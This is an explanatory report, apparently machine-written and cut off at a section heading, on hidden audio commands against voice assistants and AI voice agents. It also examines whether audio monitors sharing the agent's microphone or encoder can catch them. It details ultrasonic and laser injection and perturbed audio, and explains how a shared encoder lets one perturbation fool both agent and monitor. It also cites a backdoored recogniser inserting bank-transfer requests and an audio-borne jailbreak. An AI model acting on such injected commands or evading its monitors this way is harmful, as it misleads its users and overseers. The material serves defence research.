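# Hidden audio commands to voice agents, and whether a monitor on the same audio can catch them

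## How a machine hears a command, and where a monitor can listen

A hidden audio command is a sound that a speech system acts on as an instruction while a person nearby hears nothing, or hears only something harmless such as a song. Security researchers have built such sounds since the mid-2010s, at first to trigger phone assistants and smart speakers. These commands could now do more damage because companies sell voice agents, which take spoken input and can use tools, for example to search the web, read a calendar or send email.

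One defence is to run an audio monitor beside the agent to try to catch commands that the user did not give. The monitor examines the audio or something derived from it. But it usually gets its audio from the same microphone as the agent and often runs on similar software, so a sound that misleads one may well mislead the other. A shared misrecognition occurs when both derive the same false command from the same sound. In one respect this is worse than having no monitor, because the operator takes the agreement between the two systems as confirmation. How likely it is depends on where in the processing chain the attack takes effect and where the monitor gets its input.

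### From the air to a tool call

When a user says "move my dentist appointment to Friday", the voice vibrates the air, which moves a thin membrane in the microphone and produces a voltage that rises and falls with the vibrations. Circuits in the device amplify the voltage, filter out unwanted frequencies, and measure the result at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second for speech. These measurements, called digital samples, can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate (8,000 hertz in this case), which is enough for intelligible speech but well below the highest frequencies a young person can hear. The samples are the only information later stages have about the sound in the room.

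A microphone's output can differ from the sound in the room. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser of varying brightness at the microphones of phones and smart speakers. The microphones responded to the light as they would to sound, and the assistants carried out commands sent without any sound. DolphinAttack exploits a different weakness in microphones, which causes them to turn ultrasonic commands into speech.

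Software then condenses the samples into acoustic features. A common method cuts the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures each slice's energy in several dozen frequency bands. The result is like a picture, with time along one edge and frequency along the other. A neural network called the audio encoder converts this picture into the internal numbers that the rest of the model uses. Training has shaped those numbers to tell words apart, but they usually also carry other information, such as traces of the speaker's identity.

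Voice agents differ in what happens after the encoder. In the older design, a pipeline, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, and a text-only language model uses it to decide what to do. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) notes that pipelines remain common because they are modular and work with existing text models, even though transcription discards acoustic information. An audio language model uses the encoder's output instead of a transcript. According to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), many models use a small adapter network to project this output into the same numerical space as the text. Others replace each stretch of the output with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, producing a string of audio tokens that the language model processes much as it does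 words. At least one model does both.

Either way, the language model ends by producing a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments (the calendar, the dentist, Friday), and ordinary software executes it. Before that call, a pipeline produces a written record of the words the agent acts on, which a monitor can use, but an audio language model doesn't have to produce one. A developer can ask it for a transcript as well, but the transcript isn't guaranteed to match whatever in the sound caused the tool call.

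Audio can also reach an agent with no loudspeaker, air or microphone in between. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who uploads audio to a streaming or messaging service, or sends it over an internet call. Users often give agents this kind of audio, such as a recorded meeting to summarise or a clip to identify. The recording is supposed to be material for the task and the user's request the instruction, but an audio language model receives both through overlapping channels and may not keep them apart.

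### Five places for a monitor

The cheapest monitor reads the agent's transcript. Any text model can do this, and it can be good at spotting requests that look dangerous, but it works only with the text the recogniser has already produced. An attack by Krčo and colleagues illustrates the problem, although it tampers with the recogniser's training and involves no hidden sound. They trained a recogniser to append a request for a $5,000 bank transfer whenever one particular person spoke. The false request appeared in 96.9 percent of that person's transcripts. When the researchers passed these to agents built on GPT-4o and Claude in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5 percent of cases. A monitor reading the same transcripts could have found the transfer request, but it would have had no way to detect that the customer hadn't made it.

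A second recogniser works from an earlier stage, the digital samples, and produces its own transcript, so a mistake in the agent's encoder does not automatically affect it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists MVP-EARS, which checks several recognisers against one another, among the defences of this type. A variant gives the clip to an audio language model with a question, such as whether it contains an instruction that the user did not give. This model can in principle use what a transcript omits, such as a second voice or an odd background sound. However, it also takes instructions from audio, so the hidden command might steer it as well as the agent.

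Detectors look for signs of manipulation instead of judging the words. Some use the waveform or features computed from it. The same survey describes two examples: Samizade and colleagues trained a network to separate normal from manipulated clips using a compact description of their frequency content, while Yang and colleagues transcribed a clip both whole and in segments and looked for disagreement. A perturbation tuned to the complete recording may stop working when the recording is cut up. Other detectors examine what happens inside the agent, such as how much weight the model gives to the audio compared with the user's request. This can be an advantage because these detectors observe the error as it happens and can use the way the agent goes wrong as evidence.

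Only a separate sensor can pick up a signal before it passes through the agent's microphone. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers compare the signals from several microphones in one device, because a real voice reaches all of them and a single laser beam reaches only one. A separate sensor cannot be used for an uploaded file, because there is no physical room to put it in.

Behind these positions lies a principle that one can test. A monitor inherits every error that arises upstream of the point where it branches off, and it may repeat later errors if it uses similar components. In symbols, let *s* be the sound in the room, *M* the microphone and sampling, *F* the features, *E* the encoder and *L* everything after that. The agent's action is

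*L*(*E*(*F*(*M*(*s*)))).

A second recogniser computes *L′*(*E′*(*F′*(*M*(*s*)))), with its own features, encoder and decoder but the same input *M*(*s*). If *M* has turned an inaudible sound into speech, both systems receive that speech, and a better encoder only transcribes the false command more accurately. If the error arises in *E*, the second recogniser's chance of catching it depends on how closely *E′* resembles *E*, and they may be the same network. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) points out that many audio language models pair a reusable or open-source encoder with a proprietary language model and safety software. A developer who builds a monitor has good reason to use the same well-tested encoder.

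A monitor that inherits an error can sometimes still catch the attack. A faulty microphone signal can contain traces that real speech lacks, and a detector built to look for them might succeed where a perfect recogniser would fail. But a monitor cannot recover information that an earlier stage has discarded.

### Comparing the monitor's reading with the agent's

A monitor that isn't fooled by a hidden command can still fail to stop it. Suppose a song contains a hidden instruction, from which the agent extracts "email my calendar to this address". The monitor, a second recogniser with a different encoder, transcribes the lyrics. If the operator has set it up to check whether the audio contains anything harmful, it will approve the clip because the lyrics are harmless. The monitor's independence helps only if software compares the lyrics with the agent's transcript or proposed action and flags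 the mismatch.

| | No comparison with the agent | Comparison with the agent's transcript or action |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor hears only the harmless sound** | Monitor approves the audio, and the attack goes through | The readings differ, and the system can hold the action |
| **Monitor hears the hidden command too** | Monitor catches the attack only if the command looks suspicious in itself | The readings agree, so the comparison passes the attack; only a judgement on the command's content could still stop it |

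A monitor that judges content must pick up the hidden command to flag it, whereas comparing what the monitor and the agent pick up works only if the monitor misses the command. Judging content is also weak against hidden commands that owners also give themselves, such as asking the agent to email their calendar.

Two recognisers often transcribe names, accented speech and mumbled endings differently, so a rule that demands identical wording would raise many false alarms. If an agent handles 100,000 genuine requests a day and the comparison wrongly flags 1 percent of them (an illustrative figure), it interrupts 1,000 genuine requests daily. It probably makes more sense to check whether anything in the monitor's transcript justifies the agent's action, such as sending a particular email to a particular address. If the agent uses an audio language model that leaves no transcript, the action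 may be the only thing available to compare. A mismatch does not show which of the two systems erred, so the sensible response is often to ask the user. Sugawara and colleagues propose a similar defence against their laser attack, in which the device asks a simple randomised question before it executes a command. This defeats an attacker who cannot overhear the device.

### When both fail on the same clip

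The number that matters for security is the share of attacks that get past agent and monitor together:

P(both fail) = P(agent fooled) × P(monitor misses, given that the agent was fooled).

An example with invented figures shows how much the last term matters. An attacker plays 10,000 clips, of which 9,000 fool the agent. The other 1,000 do no harm whatever the monitor does. If the monitor misses 5 percent of the 9,000, 450 attacks get through. If it misses 95 percent, 8,550 do. A miss here means a failure anywhere in the monitoring arrangement, so a monitor that transcribes the song correctly still misses the attack if nothing compares its transcript with the agent's action.

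A recogniser's published accuracy is not a reliable estimate of that last term. Developers usually report a word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words against a reference transcript, but they measure it on ordinary speech collected without this agent in mind. The 9,000 clips are in the sample because the agent failed on them, and the attacker may have adjusted each one many times and thrown away those that did not work. If the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses, this selection also collects the monitor's failures, and the miss rate can approach 100 percent. If its weaknesses are different, each clip is just a slightly odd recording of a song, and the monitor may do about as well as usual. Two monitors with the same 5 percent word error rate on the benchmark could therefore have very different miss rates on these clips.

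By the same reasoning, a mediocre recogniser may be a better check than an excellent one. Its random errors will garble some words but will seldom produce a complete instruction to send an email. An excellent recogniser that uses the same encoder as the agent might reproduce the false command perfectly.

This argument rests on how attackers produce the clips, and there seem to be no direct measurements comparing ordinary error rates with miss rates on attack clips. The closest evidence comes from the tampered models of Krčo and colleagues. After tampering, a mid-sized version of Whisper (OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser) wrote the attacker's phrase for 90.2 percent of the target speaker's clips. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook readings, rose only from 3.46 to 4.15 percent, so anyone choosing a recogniser by that score would have noticed little. On another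 benchmark, FLEURS, the error rate roughly doubled, from 6.69 to 13.24 percent. Ordinary tests can therefore sometimes reveal this kind of damage, but both error rates were far below the 90.2 percent rate at which the attack succeeded.

Two speech recognisers with different designs can still fail on the same audio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters an internal representation of speech and then rebuilds audio from it, instead of adding noise to the recording. The resulting clips misled recognisers in the Whisper family and also CTC models, which align sound and text by a different method. Measuring how often two recognisers fail together requires testing them on attack clips.

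### What the attacker can inspect

How an attacker produces such clips depends on their access to the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers partly by what they know. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes the two extremes as white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, and black-box attackers, who have only limited access.

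White-box access to an audio model means that the attacker can run a private copy of it and calculate how each small change to the audio samples would alter the output. By repeating this calculation many times, the attacker can find an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a recording that makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* specifies that the attacker uses this access only for offline calculation and never touches the victim's copy of the model. A black-box attacker can at most send audio to the system and observe what comes back, which makes the search for a perturbation slower and less precise.

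A surrogate model lies between these ends. The attacker can inspect it and uses it in place of a closed target. A perturbation transfers if it is made for the surrogate but also works on the target. AudioHijack, perturbed audio that makes voice agents use their tools, reached commercial products this way. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* reports that the method needed a model's full weights, but that Microsoft and Mistral sell systems built on models whose weights are public.

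Monitors are exposed in the same way, and keeping a monitor secret gives it only limited protection. An attacker who has never seen the monitor but correctly guesses that it uses a popular open encoder has white-box access to its most important part. If the agent uses the same encoder, a perturbation aimed only at the agent may also fool the monitor.

### The record outside research

A short search of news reports and incident databases found no hidden audio command used outside research, but some may have been missed, since a victim who heard nothing unusual would have little to report. The known cases involve sounds that people could hear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 34* collects reports of Amazon's Alexa reacting to television, including news presenters who set off viewers' devices while covering a six-year-old's accidental order of a dollhouse. In 2017, Burger King deliberately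 triggered Google Home speakers with an advertisement and, after Google blocked it, triggered them again with slightly altered versions (Fortune, 2017). Nicholas Carlini, then a doctoral student working on hidden commands at Berkeley, said in 2018 that there was no evidence that the techniques had left the lab, as Business Standard reported, and Sugawara and colleagues had seen no sign of malicious use of their laser method. The OECD's incident monitor labels AudioHijack an "AI Incident" in *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), but an AI system generated the label and the entry describes only a demonstration. Inaudible sound has been used on the public in advertising beacons, according to Kingsley (2026) in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, a personal newsletter and so a weak source. These codes let phone apps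 track what people watch and which shops they visit, but they don't instruct any assistant to act. Hidden text has been used outside research to target AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites concealing written instructions meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

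## DolphinAttack: ultrasonic commands that the microphone turns into speech

An ultrasonic command is speech carried on a frequency above human hearing, which the microphone turns back into speech in the audible range. In the best-known demonstration, *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) at Zhejiang University in China took spoken commands such as "turn on airplane mode", shifted them above 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), roughly the upper limit of human hearing, and played them to phones, computers, a smart speaker and a car. Nearly all of the devices carried them out. The speech recognisers correctly transcribed the speech that the microphones delivered.

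### How the microphone recovers the voice

A perfect microphone would be linear: its voltage would follow the air pressure in exact proportion and contain only the frequencies present in the sound. Real microphones, and the amplifiers behind them, depart slightly from this. Zhang and colleagues model the departure by adding a squared term:

output = *A* *s*(*t*) + *B* *s*(*t*)²

Here *s*(*t*) is the sound that reaches the microphone, *A* is the ordinary gain, and *B* is a much smaller number. The squared term creates frequencies that the original sound did not contain. This effect hardly matters at the loudness of normal speech, but it becomes important with strong ultrasound.

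The attacker starts with a voice recording *m*(*t*), scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency *f*, called the carrier. AM radio works in the same way, with a radio wave in place of the tone:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*ft*)

All the energy in this signal lies close to *f*, so a person hears nothing if *f* is high enough. The microphone's squared term turns it into

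*s*(*t*)² = ½ (1 + *m*(*t*))² (1 + cos(4π*ft*)),

because cos² *x* equals ½(1 + cos 2*x*). The part multiplied by cos(4π*ft*) lies around twice the carrier frequency. Every digital microphone circuit has a low-pass filter, which blocks high frequencies before sampling, and this filter removes that part along with the original ultrasound. What gets through is

(*B*/2)(1 + *m*(*t*))² = *B*/2 + *B* *m*(*t*) + (*B*/2) *m*(*t*)².

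The constant *B*/2 makes no sound. The middle term is the attacker's voice recording, back at its original frequencies. The last term, the square of the voice, is a by-product. Most attempts to detect the attack from the recording depend on it.

For example, let *m*(*t*) be a 2 kHz tone at full strength and the carrier 25 kHz. The sound in the room then consists of three inaudible tones, at 23, 25 and 27 kHz. Squaring produces the sums and differences of every pair of tones. The differences 25 − 23 and 27 − 25 both give 2 kHz, and 27 − 23 gives 4 kHz. The sums and doubled frequencies fall between 46 and 54 kHz, where the filter blocks them. The device therefore records a 2 kHz tone of strength *B* and, from the by-product, a 4 kHz tone of strength *B*/4. If the attacker's tone is half as strong, the 2 kHz output halves but the 4 kHz output drops to a quarter, so a detector can't rely on a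 fixed ratio between the two.

Speech is harder to recover than a tone because it contains many frequencies, and the squared term combines all of them. Zhang and colleagues measured the distortion of the word "Hey" with a standard score for the difference between two voice recordings. Compared with the original, an audible playback scored 3.1 and the ultrasonic version scored 7.6. Speech recognition usually works at scores below 8, so the recovered speech was noticeably worse than an ordinary recording but still good enough to be recognised.

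### What the Zhejiang group tested

DolphinAttack assumes an attacker who cannot touch the target device but has studied another of the same model, and who can place or carry a loudspeaker nearby. The researchers tested 16 devices and seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. They tested wake words ("Hey Siri") separately from the commands that follow, and switched the assistant on by hand to test the commands. They counted an attempt as a success only if the assistant transcribed every word correctly.

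The longest distances at which this worked, in an office with ordinary background noise, varied enormously:

| Device and assistant | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s, Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo, Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch, Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7, Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p, Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge, S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
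| iPhone SE, Siri | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| Honor 7, HiVoice | 13 cm | 14 cm |
| Audi Q3, built-in system | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6s, Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus, Siri | failed | 2 cm |

The Apple devices all ran Siri, but the attack's range varied from nothing to nearly two metres. Two iPhone SEs of the same specification gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the audio hardware, since each model has its own microphones, amplifiers and filters. Newer phones were not reliably safer. The iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands from 18 centimetres away, although the older 6 Plus had resisted them.

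Noise and longer commands made the attack less reliable. On an Apple Watch with simulated office noise, "Hey Siri" and "turn on airplane mode" both worked every time. With café noise, the airplane-mode command worked in 80 percent of attempts. With street noise, it worked in 30 percent, while "Hey Siri" still worked in 90 percent. Commands containing a phone number or web address were harder for the assistant to recognise than those where it only needs a keyword. Language made little difference. Across English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish, each of three commands had an average success rate of at least 96 percent at 20 centimetres.

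Siri also tries to check that the wake phrase comes from the phone's owner. DolphinAttack tested this check on an iPhone 4s trained on one synthetic voice. Of 89 other synthetic voices, 35 activated it. Siri did not check who spoke the commands that followed, and it recognised the test command in all 89 voices. A voice check would stop some attackers, but it runs on the recovered speech, so it tests only how well the attacker has imitated the owner.

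### Longer distances

Song and Mittal, two researchers at Princeton, published a similar result in the same year. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), they played ultrasonic commands in a closed meeting room and repeated each one 50 times. An Android phone three metres away switched to airplane mode all 50 times, and an Amazon Echo two metres away added milk to a shopping list 40 times. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

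These attacks may not have been fully inaudible at the longer distances. Loudspeakers have a squared term too, so if an attacker turns up the power to reach further, the loudspeaker itself begins to turn the ultrasound into speech that people nearby can hear. According to Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), Song and Mittal's attack in *Inaudible Voice Commands* reached about three metres only by becoming partly audible, and the DolphinAttack group kept its attack quiet by accepting a range of about a metre and a half against an Echo.

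Roy and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, got around the trade-off by dividing the command's frequencies among many small loudspeakers. Each speaker leaks only a fragment, and they chose the fragments so that the combined leak is too quiet for people to hear. The microphone receives all the pieces and recovers the full command. They tested 984 commands on an Echo and 200 on phones, with 130 background noises. At about 7.3 metres (24 feet), the Echo's wake word still worked half the time on average, and the maximum distances for Siri and S Voice were 8.2 and 9.1 metres. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range.

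An attacker outside a house could therefore reach a speaker inside it if a window was open. The attack failed with the doors and windows closed, because glass and walls absorb ultrasound strongly. The group suspected that more power might overcome this but did not test it.

### Evidence from current systems

Most of the devices in these studies, and their speech recognisers, are now obsolete. The closest thing to a current test is *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used frequencies around the upper edge of hearing to attack commercial and open-source language models that accept speech. The attack used consumer loudspeakers instead of the special ultrasonic equipment of the early studies. The hidden speech was a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model abandon its safety rules. On commercial models, the attack scored up to 0.94 on a measure of how often the model did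 not refuse. In a user study, listeners could not tell the attack from background sound played alone.

So the microphone weakness still matters when a modern language model processes the audio. The attack also carried long, structured prompts, where the 2017 tests used a few words. This matters because voice agents accept much more complicated instructions than Siri did in 2017. But Ling and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which get a model to answer forbidden questions, rather than commands to send an email or make a payment. They argue that the same channel would carry other kinds of instruction, which seems likely. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to show an ultrasonic command making a voice agent use a tool, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 device survey on current phones and speakers.

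Other recent work mostly changes how the sound reaches the microphone. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) use a victim's own loudspeaker to attack the victim's microphone, so an attacker doesn't need to bring equipment into the room. UCCS Communique's *Uncovering the unheard*, a university news report about the work, lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana among the vulnerable assistants. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) send ultrasound through solid material and aim to get past barriers that block airborne sound.

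### What a second recogniser receives

Because the microphone creates the false speech before any software runs, a second recogniser receives it too, however different its design. None of these studies tested an agent and a monitor side by side, but two results come close. DolphinAttack tested two recognisers on the same iPhone SE, Siri and the voice search in Google's Chrome browser, and both transcribed the hidden command. Roy and colleagues ran recordings of their attack through Sphinx, an open-source recogniser unrelated to the assistants they attacked. It recognised the attack words about as accurately as normally spoken words.

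Comparing the agent's transcript with the monitor's doesn't reveal the attack when the two match, and adding a third or fourth recogniser, as MVP-EARS does, would only produce more matching transcripts. Judging the content of the command wouldn't catch a request as ordinary as adding milk to a shopping list, though it might stop an instruction to open the back door at three in the morning.

The agreement is weaker at the limits of the attack's range. On that iPhone SE, Siri accepted the command from up to 30 centimetres and Chrome only from up to 16. At 25 centimetres, Siri would probably have carried it out while Chrome's transcript contained an error. Street noise might cause similar disagreements. A comparison could therefore catch some weak attempts, but an attacker can avoid this by moving closer or choosing a shorter command.

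One of Roy and colleagues' failed defences shows why better processing doesn't help. They considered reconstructing the voice *m*(*t*) that an ultrasonic attack would have needed to produce a suspicious recording, then checking whether a recogniser transcribed both the same way. They realised that it always would. If the recording is an attack, the reconstructed voice is the same command with the by-product removed.

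The recovered speech is at audible frequencies, so anyone who plays back the device's recording can hear a voice giving the command. Where measuring software could not be installed, as on the Echo, DolphinAttack used calls and the playback of logged commands to examine what the microphone had picked up. An operator who keeps audio logs can therefore investigate an incident afterwards, but by then the agent has already acted, unless it has to wait for approval.

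The attack also needs a live microphone. A sound file uploaded directly to an agent never passes through a microphone's squared term, and sampling at the usual rate for speech removes any ultrasound in the file. The exception is a recording made while an attack was playing, such as a meeting recorded on a phone, because the file already contains the false speech.

### Traces left in the recording

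A monitor on the same audio can still catch the attack if it examines the signal rather than the words. DolphinAttack reports that recovered speech differed from normal recordings between 500 and 1,000 hertz. A simple classifier trained on ten recordings of "Hey Siri" correctly sorted 14 more, seven attacks and seven normal recordings. The result is encouraging but rests on very little data. A detector that catches only two in three attacks would still catch all seven in about one of every 17 such tests.

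Roy and colleagues based their detector, LipRead, on the by-product *m*(*t*)². A voice consists of a fundamental frequency, heard as pitch, and multiples of it called harmonics. None is perfectly steady, so each occupies a narrow band about 20 hertz wide. Squaring creates new frequencies equal to the differences between those present. Differences within a single band are less than about 20 hertz, so the by-product adds energy at the lowest frequencies of the recording, where genuine speech has almost none.

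Energy below 50 hertz does not prove an attack, since fans, air conditioners and wind produce it too. But the energy from the by-product *m*(*t*)² rises and falls with the voice, unlike the rumble of a fan. LipRead measures the power below 50 hertz and how closely its changes over time follow the power at the speaker's pitch. It also measures how asymmetric the waveform's peaks are. Because *m*(*t*)² is never negative, it pushes the peaks in one direction, while those of normal speech are roughly balanced.

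An attacker who knows this can add noise to hide the pattern, but the noise raises the energy below 50 hertz, which the detector also measures, and so makes the attack more visible there. Roy and colleagues made 4,000 attempts to evade the first two measurements, 500 of them with carefully designed distortions, and compared the results with 450 genuine spoken words. Some attacks came too close to genuine speech, so they added the third measurement. With all three, the detector withstood the four kinds of injected noise they tried.

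The LipRead collection contained seven hours of attacks and five hours of genuine commands. LipRead found 98 percent of the attacks, and 97 percent of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The 97 percent figure depends on how common attacks are. If both percentages describe that collection, LipRead wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the genuine speech. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 genuine requests and ten attacks a day would get roughly 4,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones.

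Roy and colleagues say they have no proof that an attacker couldn't remove the traces. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, a team that includes several members of the DolphinAttack group, later found in *EarArray* (2021) that the traces vary between devices. The lopsided peaks appeared on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but were no use on an iPhone 4S or iPhone SE. They also cite 2019 work by He and colleagues reporting that an attacker can conceal all three of LipRead's features.

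*Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) proposes a software defence that deals with differences between devices by learning what ordinary recordings look like and treating departures from them as suspicious. Such a detector doesn't need examples of every attack on every phone, but it may also flag innocent recordings that are unusual, such as those from a cheap headset or a very noisy kitchen. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider class of signals from outside the normal hearing range and reports an average AUC of 98 percent across sensors, recorders, smartphones and tablets. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. It summarises performance over all alarm thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator should expect at the threshold they choose.

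The by-product seems to be a stable target in principle, since it follows from the same squaring that makes the attack work. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025), which describes a newer way to deliver the ultrasound, arrives at the same *m*(*t*)² term. In practice, the by-product may not reach the monitor. Traditional telephone audio cuts off everything below about 300 hertz, and on other calls noise suppression may remove low rumble. A data-centre monitor that receives the audio after such processing cannot use LipRead's main evidence, even though the words of the command arrive intact, so the detector belongs on the device, close to the microphone.

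### Changing the microphone

The more direct solution is to keep the false speech from forming. An ordinary voice microphone doesn't need to respond to ultrasound, and Zhang and colleagues recommend designs that suppress it. They cite the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their commands well, as evidence that this is possible. They also propose a circuit that detects modulated ultrasound before the low-pass filter, computes the speech it would produce, and subtracts that speech from the signal.

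Existing microphones don't stop the attack because they filter out high frequencies only after the membrane and amplifier have created the false speech, which is at frequencies the filter is meant to let through. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that a filter placed before the amplifier can reduce the effect, but that altering commercial microphones and attaching external filters both have practical difficulties. A software update can't add such a filter to devices people already own. The membrane also contributes to the squared term, so a filter between the membrane and amplifier would only partly prevent the false speech.

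Adding a second microphone that records ultrasound is simpler than redesigning the existing one. Roy and colleagues consider detection easy if the manufacturer can do this, because the second microphone would pick up the attack's ultrasound, which the agent's own microphone discards. A normal voice command doesn't require strong ultrasound that rises and falls with the words, so a monitor that detected it would have a clear reason to raise an alarm.

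A defender can also use ultrasound, as in *SUAD*, which emits an inaudible signal meant to garble ultrasonic commands without affecting normal speech. Zhang and colleagues object to earlier defences of this type, which emit ultrasound constantly. They say exposure has been linked to headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and that the ultrasound disturbs cats and dogs. They wanted a method that needed no transmitter or new hardware.

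### EarArray: comparing loudness across microphones

EarArray, the result of that work, uses the multiple microphones already built into many phones and smart speakers. It depends on how sound travels around a solid object. At 500 hertz, a sound wave is nearly 70 centimetres long, much larger than a smart speaker, so it bends around the device and reaches every side at similar strength. At 25 kHz, the wave is about 1.4 centimetres long. The device blocks it and casts an acoustic shadow, so the microphones facing the source receive far more sound than those at the back. Air also absorbs high frequencies faster, but this matters less than the shadow over the width of a smart speaker.

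By the time EarArray receives the signals, the filters have removed the ultrasound and each channel contains ordinary-sounding speech. But the loudness of that speech depends on how much ultrasound reached each microphone, and the squared term exaggerates the differences. If the ultrasound at the back microphone has a third of the amplitude it has at the front, the speech recovered at the back has a ninth of the amplitude. A genuine voice from the same spot would be almost equally loud at both microphones.

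The software splits the speech into short windows and measures each channel's energy between 50 and 2,000 hertz. It then calculates the gap between the loudest and quietest channels, the overall spread, and how similar the frequency content is in the two channels that differ most. A classifier uses all three numbers to separate ultrasonic commands from normal speech, because one would not have been enough. In a preliminary test with a single tone, the measured unevenness between channels ranged from 0.17 to 0.5 for audible sound and from 0.65 to 1 for ultrasound at 30 centimetres, but the two ranges overlapped slightly at longer distances.

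Zhang and colleagues built two versions of EarArray, a cylinder about the size of a smart speaker with five microphones and a phone-sized block with three. They recorded 25 volunteers speaking five commands and played the recordings both normally and by ultrasound from different directions. EarArray distinguished normal playback from ultrasound with about 99 percent accuracy and identified the attacker's general direction at least 97.89 percent of the time. Distance made little difference between 30 centimetres and three metres. Accuracy stayed near 98 percent or better with an obstacle in the way or walls close by. Loud background noise slightly reduced the share of attacks it caught. The phone-sized version's accuracy stayed above 96.8 percent.

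EarArray's true positive rate fell to 85.7 percent when two identical ultrasonic sources played from opposite sides of the cylinder at equal distances, because the shadows partly filled in. About one attack in seven got past it. Roy and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea in 2018, comparing loudness between microphones about seven centimetres apart, but abandoned it because two beams from opposite directions made the attack look like a normal voice. EarArray holds up better, perhaps because its microphones face different ways and its classifier uses more than one measurement. But an attacker who could repeat the command five times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one past the detector, if the attempts were independent, though the first four might well set off alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a different arrangement of microphones could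 fix this weakness, and leave it to future work.

These figures all come from the team's own prototypes. The team could not test EarArray on an Echo or iPhone because they had no permission to record the separate microphone channels of commercial devices. The smart speakers they surveyed had all their microphones on one flat surface, whereas the cylindrical prototype had four of its five around the side, where the shadow is easiest to measure. EarArray also needs at least three microphones, and some popular devices had only two.

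Anyone who builds a voice agent as an app or a cloud service would face the same lack of access. Phones and speakers typically combine the signals from their microphones into one cleaned-up stream, which no longer contains the differences between channels that EarArray needs. Apple, Amazon or Samsung could still run it on their own hardware.

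## Carlini and Wagner's perturbed recordings, and why they rarely fooled a second recogniser

An ultrasonic command turns into real speech inside the microphone, so any good recogniser will transcribe it. A perturbed recording contains no spoken command, and a person who plays it back hears the original recording, perhaps with some faint noise. The perturbation exploits what one particular model learned in training, so a second recogniser may transcribe something quite different. Most experiments on how often this happens date from 2020 to 2022 and used recognisers that are now obsolete.

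### Distorted speech, with people as the monitor

The work began with cruder sounds. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) distorted spoken commands so that phones could still recognise them but most people could not. The first method required no knowledge of how the target recogniser worked internally. Recognisers reduce sound to acoustic features and discard the rest, so the researchers computed the kind of features recognisers typically use from a spoken command and built a new sound from those alone. This removed much of what people use to follow speech. The researchers played the results to two phones running Google's recogniser, with background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe them. The table gives the share of attempts in which the phones and the workers got the command right.

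| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

People understood the distorted "call 911" better than the normal version. The researchers had chosen each distorted sound by ear, already knowing the words, and they misjudged this one. They also suggest that American listeners may be primed to recognise the phrase. People understood the other two distorted commands about 24 percent of the time overall. They could replay each clip and earned a bonus for every correct answer, so a phone's owner who heard a command once would probably do worse.

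The second method relied on full knowledge of how Sphinx, the open-source recogniser, works. The researchers made each speech sound much shorter than in natural speech. Sphinx can still recognise speech shortened this way, but people cannot. Sphinx recognised one such command 82 of the 100 times it was played through a loudspeaker half a metre away in a quiet room. Only one of 377 transcriptions by people had the right meaning. In a further test, the researchers placed a distorted phrase between two ordinary spoken ones. Only 24 percent of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the others apparently took it for noise.

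A person in the room is an independent monitor here, since almost nobody hears the false command. But someone who hears a burst of noise has no reason to check their phone. Carlini and colleagues consider making the device beep or buzz when it accepts a command, so the owner could compare that alert with what they heard. This helps only if the owner is present and can still undo the action.

### Keeping the change quiet and choosing the sentence

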